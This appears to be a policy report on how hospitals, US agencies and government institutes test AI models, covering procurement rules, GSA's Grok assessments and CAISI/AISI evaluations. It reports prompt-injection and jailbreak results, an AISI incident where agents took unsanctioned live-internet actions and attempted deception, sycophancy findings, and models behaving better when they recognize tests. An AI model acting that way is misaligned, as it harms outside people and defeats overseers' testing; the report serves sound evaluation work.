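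Hostile instructions worked even more often. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) inserted hidden instructions to give harmful advice into simulated conversations, and the models followed them in 102 of 108. In some cases they recommended drugs known to damage a fetus, such as thalidomide, to pregnant patients. Most of the models were small, cheap versions.

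All three teams tested models that developers have since replaced, so their figures are a poor guide to products on sale in late 2026, but their methods are still useful. A hospital could take 200 old cases, remove a laboratory result from each, and count how often an assistant flags the missing result instead of guessing. It could also reword the cases or add a false allergy, and repeat the tests after every update. These tests need far fewer patients than a sepsis study because staff create the errors and know the right answers in advance. Hospitals also took part in Singapore's pilot of independent testing.

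No federal purchasing or accreditation rule for American hospitals appears to require results like these. The FDA may receive some for products that count as devices. It also expects makers of connected devices to test their security, but a penetration test need not include prompt injection. The repealed ONC rule required developers to consider robustness but not to report a score for it.

### What clinical outcomes leave out

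Medicine is ahead of banking and insurance in checking AI outputs, partly because its records include diagnoses, readmissions and deaths, and partly because it has a tradition of publishing bad results. The Michigan researchers could name Epic's model and publish its error rates, while the answers in the insurance regulators' pilot are confidential. Even simple records can give the government a reason to check an AI's decisions. In a Medicare pilot, AI assists with prior authorization, the decision on whether Medicare will cover a treatment before the patient receives it. The AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, according to documents described by Nonalgorithmic. Clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. This alone doesn't prove the AI wrong, since a cautious system that passes every doubtful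 case to a clinician would produce the same pattern.

Outcomes can also mislead, because doctors act on the predictions. Suppose 20 of 100 patients flagged for sepsis would develop it without treatment, and early antibiotics prevent 8 of those cases. The records will show 12 cases and 88 apparent false alarms, so the model will look less accurate because its alerts led to effective treatment. Researchers can deal with this by running the model for a few months without showing anyone its alerts, or by comparing wards that use it with wards that do not.

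Misuse is even harder to detect from clinical outcomes. A doctor might ask a note-writing assistant to make a ten-minute visit sound complicated enough for a higher fee. This doesn't affect the patient's recovery, so a hospital that tracks only recoveries and complications will not notice. Hospitals tend to assume that the staff who use a clinical tool are trustworthy, and most are. A billing specialist could still test for this misuse in an afternoon by asking the assistant for 50 improper changes and counting how many it makes.

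Deception can also cause harm long after the visit. A note-writing assistant might record that the doctor examined the patient's abdomen when the doctor only asked about it. Another doctor may rely on that note six months later and skip the examination. A hospital can catch such errors by comparing a sample of notes with recordings of the visits, but vendors often delete the audio soon after drafting the note, for good privacy reasons. The hospital therefore has to arrange the comparison in the contract, with patients' consent, before the first visit.

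## US federal contract terms on model behavior

The US government can ask an AI vendor for terms that a rural hospital or a community bank would not get. Its agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, excluding those of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which is nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has told agencies to test the riskiest of these systems before using them, and to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Since October 2026, new General Services Administration (GSA) contracts for language models that handle government data have also given the government the right to test the model and to stop using it.

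### The duty to test high-impact AI

OMB issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. When the White House (2025) announced them, the federal Chief Information Officer, Greg Barbaccia, blamed slow adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI. It includes measures to keep them from becoming dependent on one vendor, and it suggests that they ask for updated disclosures when a vendor adds AI features. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI and contains the duty to test.

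That duty applies to "high-impact" uses, meaning those in which a system's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a person signs off on every decision. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, and an official who disagrees must tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

The agency that uses the system must test it before deployment, assess its likely effects, watch for harm, train staff, build in fail-safes and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to do all this or stop using the system. American banks face no rule this strict for their chatbots. OMB also encourages agencies to test in real-world conditions and to check whether the developer trained the model on the test data, which would inflate its score.

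An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operation". The agency must report the waiver publicly. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found hardly any waivers in use. In one, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Energy Department waived the independent review of a tool that searches old documents for lessons learned, even though it had not classed the tool as high-impact.

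After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, some of which help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. The rule seems to have taken some systems out of service. But a completed form is a department's account of its own testing, and someone deciding whether to trust the colonoscopy tool would also want to know its rate of missed polyps.

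Other agencies had made less progress. NASA said its one high-impact AI use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring as in progress and the independent review as incomplete. The departments of Justice, Transportation, Commerce, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had published no update.

Agencies can also avoid the duty by deciding that a use is not high-impact. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory this way in its April inventory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These decisions may be correct, since an assistant that drafts emails is rarely used to decide anyone's rights. The differences between departments are harder to explain. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reports that Veterans Affairs classified 59% of its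 uses as high-impact, Justice 36% and Homeland Security 23%. Health and Human Services classified only two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact, although OMB presumes that uses with a significant effect on human health belong in that category.

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the civil service, said that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside M-25-21's "high-impact" category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). If software ranks 400 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20, the software has in effect rejected 380 people, even though the recruiter makes every final choice. An agency that applied OPM's view to this software would have no duty under M-25-21 to check whether it ranked applicants well.

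### Truth and neutrality, checked through documents

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". OMB's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), explains how agencies should apply the order.

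The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

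These rules cover every language model that an agency buys, whatever the agency uses it for. They don't bind national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply them there too. Agencies must include terms on the principles in new contracts and, where practicable, should add such terms to existing contracts before extending them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

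OMB tells agencies to get enough information from the vendor to decide whether a model complies. Some items are compulsory in every solicitation, and an agency can ask for the others if its planned use calls for them:

| Evidence | Must the agency request it? | What the agency could learn about behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Which uses the developer permits, but not whether the model refuses the others |
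| Model, system or data card | Yes | Often the developer's own benchmark scores and a list of known risks |
| User resources, such as tutorials | Yes | How to get good results from the product |
| A channel for user feedback, which can be a general inbox | Yes | Nothing before purchase; complaints afterwards |
| Details of training, system prompts, content filters and red teaming | Optional | What the developer did to shape the answers |
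| Bias evaluations, with methods, and benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy | Optional | The vendor's results on tests that it chose |
| Controls for the customer, such as added instructions, source citations and tools for comparing models | Optional | Possibly a good deal, if the agency uses the tools to run its own tests |
| Changes that a reseller made to the model | Optional | How the product differs from the base model |

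A large developer will already have published most of the four compulsory items for its ordinary customers. An agency could collect all four in an afternoon and record that it had met the minimum without testing the model. Although the standard concerns the model's output, an agency can check compliance almost entirely by reading the vendor's documents.

Documents are a suitable way to check part of the neutrality principle, because that part concerns what developers intend. A model might lean to one side because of its training data, without anyone planning it. A tester could measure the lean but could not tell from the model's answers whether it was deliberate. The developer's training instructions would be better evidence of that. Truthfulness does not depend on intent, and an agency can test it by asking the model questions with known answers.

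OMB's example of a bias evaluation is a test using paired prompts on political topics. Suppose a vendor writes 200 pairs of requests that differ only in which side they take, such as a speech for a higher minimum wage and a speech against one. The model handles both requests alike in 184 pairs, refuses only the speech against in 14, and refuses only the speech for in 2. If the model had no lean, the 16 uneven pairs should split roughly evenly, and a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance only about 4 times in 1,000. The vendor could truthfully call this result 92% even-handed. An agency that received only the percentage would not know that 14 of the 16 uneven pairs went the same way, so it matters that OMB suggests asking for the method as well.

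Equal treatment can also conflict with the truth. A model that gave equally confident answers to "show that vaccines cause autism" and "show that they do not" would do well on a paired test but badly on accuracy. OMB does not say which principle should take priority, though it says truth-seeking probably matters more than neutrality for some tools, such as one that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

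Many agencies buy models through resellers or as part of other software, and OMB concedes that these sellers can supply only what the developer is willing to share. It also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. This does little to hinder testing, since anyone who can use a model can measure its answers.

### When a vendor can lose the contract

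M-26-04 tells agencies to describe the relevant evidence requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". A requirement is material if it matters enough to affect whether the government would award the contract or pay the bill. This wording supports a termination for default, in which the government ends a contract because the contractor failed to perform. Such a termination is much worse for a vendor than a decision not to renew.

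OMB reserves termination for vendors that refuse to correct an identified failure. An agency that found slanted answers about tax policy would first report them and ask for a correction. A vendor that changed its system prompt the following week would probably keep the contract, even if it had corrected only the answers cited in the complaint. The agency could check by asking 50 new questions on the same topics, but the memo does not require this.

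OMB applies the word "material" to its lists of evidence, which may make missing documents easier to act on than bad model behavior. A contracting officer can see immediately that a vendor never sent a system card, but to show that a model is not neutral, the officer would need a test, a threshold and an answer to the vendor's objections. OMB provides none of these.

### GSA's clause and its right to test

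GSA went further in clause GSAR 552.239-7001, which it issued on 28 September 2026. The clause became mandatory for new GSA solicitations on 19 October, and MeriTalk reports that contracting officers may add it to older contracts. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its purchasing regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking.

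The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and the model will receive or produce government data. It generally excludes tools that a contractor uses only in its own back office. Most of the clause concerns data and suppliers. Vendors may not train models on government data without permission, must keep that data separate from other customers' data, and must delete it when the contract ends. They must generally store it on agreed premises or in FedRAMP-authorized services. They must also vet subcontractors and disclose any changes they made to a model for a foreign government.

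Several of the reporting duties would help a buyer track a model's behavior. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) says a vendor must give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a language model. The vendor must also report an incident that affects government data within 72 hours of discovering it.

Another deadline concerns model behavior directly. Within seven days, a vendor must report any material change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the model less truthful, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The vendor can do this reliably only if it tests the model before and after each change. Suppose it asks 500 factual questions each time, and the model's accuracy falls from 96% to 93%. If each set of questions is a fresh random sample and the model's true accuracy has not changed, a difference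 that large would arise only about 4% of the time. With 100 questions, it would arise about a third of the time, so a vendor that tests less could reasonably say it had found no clear change to report.

The clause also requires a record that could expose some kinds of deception. If a product reasons in steps, retrieves documents or acts as an agent, the vendor must give the government a summary of the recorded steps and an audit trail. If a benefits assistant claimed to have filed a form, an agency could check that claim against the recorded steps. The agency would need to know how the vendor produces the summary, because one written by the same model could repeat a false claim.

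The clause's most unusual term lets the government run its own automated tests of the model. These can cover whether the model is truthful, safe and unbiased, whether it produces "unsolicited ideological content", and anything else the government chooses to measure. The government may also suspend use of the model at any time. The buyer can therefore test the model itself and act on the result, without having to rely on the vendor's description of its own tests. But GSA's clause does not require these assessments, so an agency could sign many contracts containing it without ever testing a model.

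No public record appears to show that GSA has used the right. The clause became mandatory only in October, and any testing under it might not become public.

### From the first draft to the final clause

GSA rewrote the clause twice in response to comments. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft, covered all "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". The agency had planned to add it to its Multiple Award Schedule catalogue but delayed it, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. It then published a narrower draft on language models in June. LexBlog describes further terms of the first version, and Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* those of the second. The terms closest to model behavior changed as follows:

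| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Vendor must follow the Unbiased AI Principles, with a ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" | Ban stays, with a list of ways such content could enter, such as fine-tuning and system prompts | Ban dropped; vendor must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective |
| Government tests | At any time, with the government's own benchmarks | The same, without notice; government reveals its benchmarks only if it cites bias as grounds for acting against the vendor | Automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors |
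| Suspension | For noncompliance | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | At any time |
| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Vendor may owe reasonable costs | The same, up to a cap that the contracting officer sets | Up to 25% of the affected order |

So the standard for vendors became less strict, while the government's power to suspend a model became broader. A vendor that must use reasonable efforts can defend itself by showing what it did, even if the model still gives slanted answers. This moves the test of vendor compliance back towards evidence of process.

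LexBlog reports that the first draft would also have barred vendors from refusing certain requests because of their own discretionary policies. Refusals are part of a developer's protection against misuse, so the ban could have left buyers with weaker safeguards. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discusses the draft in the context of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began over similar limits. FedScoop, MeriTalk and Legal 500 do not mention the ban in their accounts of the final clause.

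Industry got many of the changes it asked for. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) says the June draft protects trade secrets and gives vendors written notice and a chance to fix a problem before termination. PSC (2026), the trade association for government contractors, welcomed a narrower license over vendors' products but objected that prime contractors could not realistically impose the terms on developers who release models for anyone to download. Nvidia argued that obligations should depend on who handles the data, not who made the model, and the final clause limits those terms to subcontractors that handle government data. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

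Reactions to the final text were more favorable but still cautious. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the retreat from the Unbiased AI Principles, which she called technically and contractually unworkable. The clause still lets the government ask for documents and testing methods tied to those principles. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, saw "many improvements" but thought some terms could still keep companies out of the federal market.

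Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, said the power to suspend a model at any time is promising because AI tools can behave in unexpected ways. He also warned that an official could use the loosely worded standard to "force the hand of a vendor". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supports evaluating models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears officials could decide a certain kind of content is ideological and refuse to work with a vendor on that basis.

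### GSA's tests of Grok

GSA was testing models for safety well before it had this clause. In 2025 its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop that the agency had developed a red-teaming method, set standards for evaluating harm, and formed a safety team to approve "families" of models. It was studying how well models withstand attacks and how readily they produce hate speech. The models included Elon Musk's xAI's Grok. That July, Grok had posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed a code update. According to FedScoop, Wired then reported that GSA had dropped a planned deal with xAI, and two of Wired's sources believed the remarks were the reason.

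GSA signed a deal with xAI in September 2025. GSA announced that the deal covers Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast until March 2027, and each agency pays 42 cents. An agency official said the safety team had tested Grok 4 and found that it met GSA's guidelines, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*.

Five months later, the Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) described a very different finding, in a report that a GSA team had sent to senior officials. The report concluded that Grok-4 was not safe or aligned enough for ordinary use by federal agencies, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces scrutiny from federal agencies amid Pentagon-Anthropic standoff*, which quotes the Journal. The team called the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users, and easy to corrupt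 with biased data. It also found "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations".

In the statement the Journal quotes, Josh Gruenbaum, who heads GSA's purchasing arm, did not dispute the findings. He said that GSA evaluates leading models rigorously, had followed its procedures, and would "keep it on schedule", apparently a reference to its purchasing catalogue. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Journal. According to the Journal's sources, safety concerns were largely why GSA kept Grok off USAi, a site where federal employees can try different models. Officials had nevertheless been told to put xAI's logo on the site.

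The public record does not show how GSA's team went from a pass to a fail, how many prompts it used, what Grok scored, how its rivals did or where the pass mark was. The two findings may be compatible. "Unguarded" presumably means that the team tested the model without a protective system prompt or filters. These can change a safety score a great deal, so Grok might have met GSA's guidelines with them and failed without them. An agency would then need to know which configuration it was buying, and GSA has not published that.

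Other parts of the government had similar doubts. The Journal reports that in a classified review in November 2024, the National Security Agency found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with some other models, including Anthropic's Claude. Under the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office declined to use Grok, partly because it thought xAI had not tried hard enough to break into its own model. In February 2026 a Pentagon spokesman said the department looked forward to deploying Grok. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Defense Secretary in a letter how he planned to reduce the risks of using it in classified systems.

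Civilian agencies have used Grok very little. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* counted more than 400 uses in the 2025 federal inventories that named a vendor. Only 3 involved Grok, compared with 234 for products based on OpenAI's models, 33 for Google's and 26 for Claude. Grok's competitors also charged agencies almost nothing, so price can't explain the gap. The Journal's publication of the GSA report can't explain it either, because the figures describe 2025. The antisemitic posts may have put agencies off, or agencies may have preferred tools their staff already knew.

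The agencies that used Grok don't seem to have waited for test results. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory began a pilot in June 2025. The following winter, the Energy Department's inventory still listed the pre-deployment testing as in progress, according to FedScoop's *An Energy Department-run national lab is piloting xAI’s Grok*. Health and Human Services used xAI's products to draft documents and manage social media posts. After the Journal's story, the Agriculture Department continued to sponsor xAI's application for FedRAMP's highest level of authorization, as FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization* reported in April 2026. That process involves more than 400 security controls, but GSA's reported concerns about sycophancy and unsafe compliance are not cloud security issues.

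### Testing behavior and policing opinions

The Grok case gives critics of the neutrality rules some of their best evidence. A coalition of more than 30 advocacy groups has asked OMB three times to bar the model, arguing that its record violates the government's requirement for neutral and truthful AI. A member of the coalition writes in Lawfare that the administration objects to ideological bias on paper but seems to accept certain biases in practice. An essay in Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, argues that existing rules oblige agencies to suspend Grok until they complete a full safety review. If officials can overlook a bad result for one vendor and act on a milder one for another, they can use the tests as a technical excuse for political decisions.

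The wording of GSA's clause allows that. A contractor can't prepare for a test of "other factors determined by the Government", and the government can suspend a model without testing it. A developer worried about losing federal sales might also adjust its model's answers on a contested subject in advance. If it sells the same model to everyone, schools and newspapers would get the adjusted answers too.

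The argument for the clause is that a buyer should be able to check what it has bought. None of the standard questionnaires for American banks, insurers or hospitals gives the buyer a contractual right to test a vendor's model, though a bank with enough bargaining power can negotiate one. Any buyer also has good reason to care about truthfulness and safety. For example, an agency that answers questions about veterans' benefits needs to know how often its assistant answers incorrectly, whatever people think of the assistant's political slant.

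Supporters can overstate how much the right to test adds, because GSA red-teamed Grok in 2025 without it and any agency with an account can ask a model questions. The clause is more useful after the purchase, when it lets the government test again if the vendor changes the model, keeps the vendor from treating the test as a breach of its terms of use, and gives officials clear authority to act on a bad result. A stronger right to test would not have changed GSA's decision on Grok, since the agency already had an unfavorable report from its own staff and its leaders chose to keep selling the product to agencies.

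GSA could keep the useful part of the clause and reduce the danger by setting rules for its own tests. It could drop "unsolicited ideological content" from the list or define it, give every vendor the same test, and set the pass mark before seeing the scores. In March 2026, GSA announced that experts at CAISI, the NIST center that has since become CAISSI, would help it choose benchmarks and test models in real federal workflows.

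Secret test questions are easier to defend than secret standards. If GSA published its questions, developers could train on them, and a high score would mean little. But it could publish the topics, the scoring method and a few sample questions while keeping the rest secret, much as exam boards do. A vendor that failed could then ask an independent reviewer to inspect the secret questions. Under the June draft, GSA would have revealed its benchmarks to a vendor only when it cited bias as a reason for acting against that vendor, which might already have lost the contract by then.

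## Government institutes that test models for misuse and deception

The NIST center that agreed to help GSA choose benchmarks also tests advanced models. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center and its larger UK counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), both run models to test whether they would help an attacker. AISI has also reported an unusually clear case of AI agents deceiving people.

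### Access by agreement

CAISI's early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other leading developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

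AISI has no direct regulatory powers either. It has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Neither institute needs permission to test an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Most of CAISI's published evaluations cover open-weight models from China, so an American bank can learn more from them about DeepSeek than about the American models it is more likely to buy. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months.

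In June 2026 the Trump administration told CAISI to pause its public reports, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Two assessments of Chinese models still came out in July. By 8 November the center had stopped publishing research and had no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The White House had removed one director in April after four days, and his successor resigned in July.

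### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The reported pause was tied to an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

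A developer that refuses access therefore breaks no rule. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The threshold also covers only cyber capability, so a model would not meet it by routinely misreporting its own work.

The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers, but the order does not mention sharing them with buyers. It names rural hospitals and community banks as organizations that should get better access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A rural hospital could in principle receive one of these models without seeing the assessment used to classify it as covered.

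MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026) reported that Democratic senators asked the White House, days after the 60-day deadline, to explain how it was assessing frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers do the assessments and leave the final decision to the agencies.

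### Comparisons of Chinese and American models

In September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

One test measured agent hijacking, which is prompt injection aimed at an agent. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow planted instructions than those built on the American frontier models. Another test used a jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

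A bank could reasonably rule out that DeepSeek model for an agent that reads customers' letters. But the bank can't tell from a ratio of 12 whether the American models are safe enough. The DeepSeek model would follow 6% of planted instructions if the American models followed 0.5%, and 60% if they followed 5%. In the second case, the bank might not want either near a payment system. The 8% figure is also an average, so a bank can't use it to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates", and a national comparison is more useful for making that claim than for choosing a model to buy.

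CAISI's later and more detailed *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The testers placed 31 publicly known hijacking attacks in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents. For each model, they chose the attacks that worked best on practice cases, then used them to score the model on new cases. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

The testers then used an automated system to develop new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models. A buyer who saw only the first result might have thought GLM-5.2 was as safe as any of the others. CAISI had already concluded from earlier experiments that hijacking tests need to adapt, because a system that resists known attacks may still have other weaknesses.

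The misuse results were mixed too. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when the testers added a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved developing software exploits without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI gave buyers evidence on hijacking and safeguards, for which Z.ai had reported no results.

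### DualChem and ambiguous requests

Many requests are hard to judge because an honest chemist and a dangerous one might ask the same thing. In autumn 2026 Scale AI, which sells AI testing and evaluation, published DualChem, a benchmark for studying how models handle such questions. It was the first benchmark from a research partnership with CAISSI that began in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

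Experts selected 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful applications, and Scale tested about 30 models on them. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. They often differed from the experts on how serious a question's harmful uses were. They usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. Scale's researchers did not find more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, although they had expected to.

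A hospital pharmacy might want a model that scores well on accuracy in chemistry, because its staff ask legitimate chemistry questions. A supervisor worried about chemical weapons could see the same score as a warning. The pharmacy would also want to know how often the model refuses harmless questions, since a model that refused all 600 would be useless to it.

### Unsanctioned actions in a British test

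On 28 July 2026 AISI discovered that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had acted against real people and organizations. The agents' task was to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
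|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The test conditions were unusually permissive. AISI gave the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and actions), and did not specifically tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs without that mistake. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence that the agents caused real-world harm.

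The 21% isn't the chance that a bank's own assistant will misbehave, because nobody sells Mythos 5 in that configuration. The incident does show that an agent can try to deceive people without being told to. AISI says the deception arose as a by-product of pursuing the task. The Hugging Face breach that month seems to have arisen in much the same way, while OpenAI's models were trying to complete a test.

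AISI had not designed the evaluation to look for deception. Its security team noticed unusual network traffic, and staff then read the records of what the agents had done. A tester who checked only whether each agent had solved the challenge could have missed all 19 actions. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that older methods check, for example, whether an agent booked the right flight, but miss any serious mistake it made along the way.

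### How much a clean record proves

The five other models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, but how reassuring that is depends on the number of runs. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* runs are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

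With 44 clean runs across five models, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 7% if the models are pooled. If each model had about nine runs, the bound for any one of them would be about 28%. These bounds may be even less reliable because AISI found that some agents had influenced later runs, so the runs were not fully independent.

To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the tester needs about 47,000 runs in total to support the same claim. Even at that rate, a bank whose assistant handles a million conversations a year would expect 100 failures a year.

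A bank could automate asking a model 30,000 short questions fairly cheaply, but long agent tasks cost much more. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 had ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company's network, each with up to 100 million tokens. Running 30,000 such attempts could use up to 3 trillion tokens.

Kimi K3 completed the attack once, which proved that it could, but a 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. Institutes can therefore establish in a few runs that a model is capable of something dangerous, but showing that a model almost never does something takes far more runs than they usually have.

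### When a model recognizes the test

More test runs don't help much if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Suppose an assistant lies about its work in 5% of real tasks. If it recognizes 80% of test tasks and never lies in those, but lies at its usual rate in the rest, a tester would see lies in only 1% of test tasks.

Evaluation awareness weakens the rule of three in the same way, because the runs in which the model recognized the test say nothing about how it behaves otherwise. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in real use, assuming that the model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and that the other test runs resemble real use:

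| Clean runs | Model recognizes no tests | Model recognizes half | Model recognizes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

If a model recognizes every test, no number of clean runs is enough to show how it behaves outside testing. Testers also rarely know how often a model recognizes tests. After reviewing all its runs, AISI could not say for certain when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario, and it described the evidence so far as mixed.

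The AISI case also shows that evaluation awareness could make a model look worse, because an agent that thinks its targets are fictional might do things it would not do to real people. That would somewhat reassure a buyer, although an agent that mistakes real people for fictional ones is still dangerous.

Tests for deception are the most likely to be distorted by a model recognizing that it is being tested. Recognizing a test usually won't help a model understand a misspelled question that it otherwise couldn't. A misuse tester can send exactly the request a criminal would, which gives the model little evidence of a test. To test for deception, however, the tester usually has to invent a situation in which the model could gain from lying and seems unlikely to be caught, and such situations can look contrived. A deceptive model would also have a particular reason to behave well whenever it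 suspected that its overseers were watching.

Buyers have one advantage over the institutes, which is that they can check a model's real work and don't have to disguise a test. A bank, for example, can compare its assistant's reports of blocked cards with the log. But it would find a lie only after the assistant had told it to a customer.

### Testing with the safeguards off

Developers often supply CAISI with models whose safeguards are reduced or missing, as Edwards reports, and AISI can switch off some filters itself. This makes sense for measuring what a model can do, since a refusal could hide a dangerous skill and a determined attacker might get past the filters. But a hospital that buys the ordinary commercial version gets it with the filters on.

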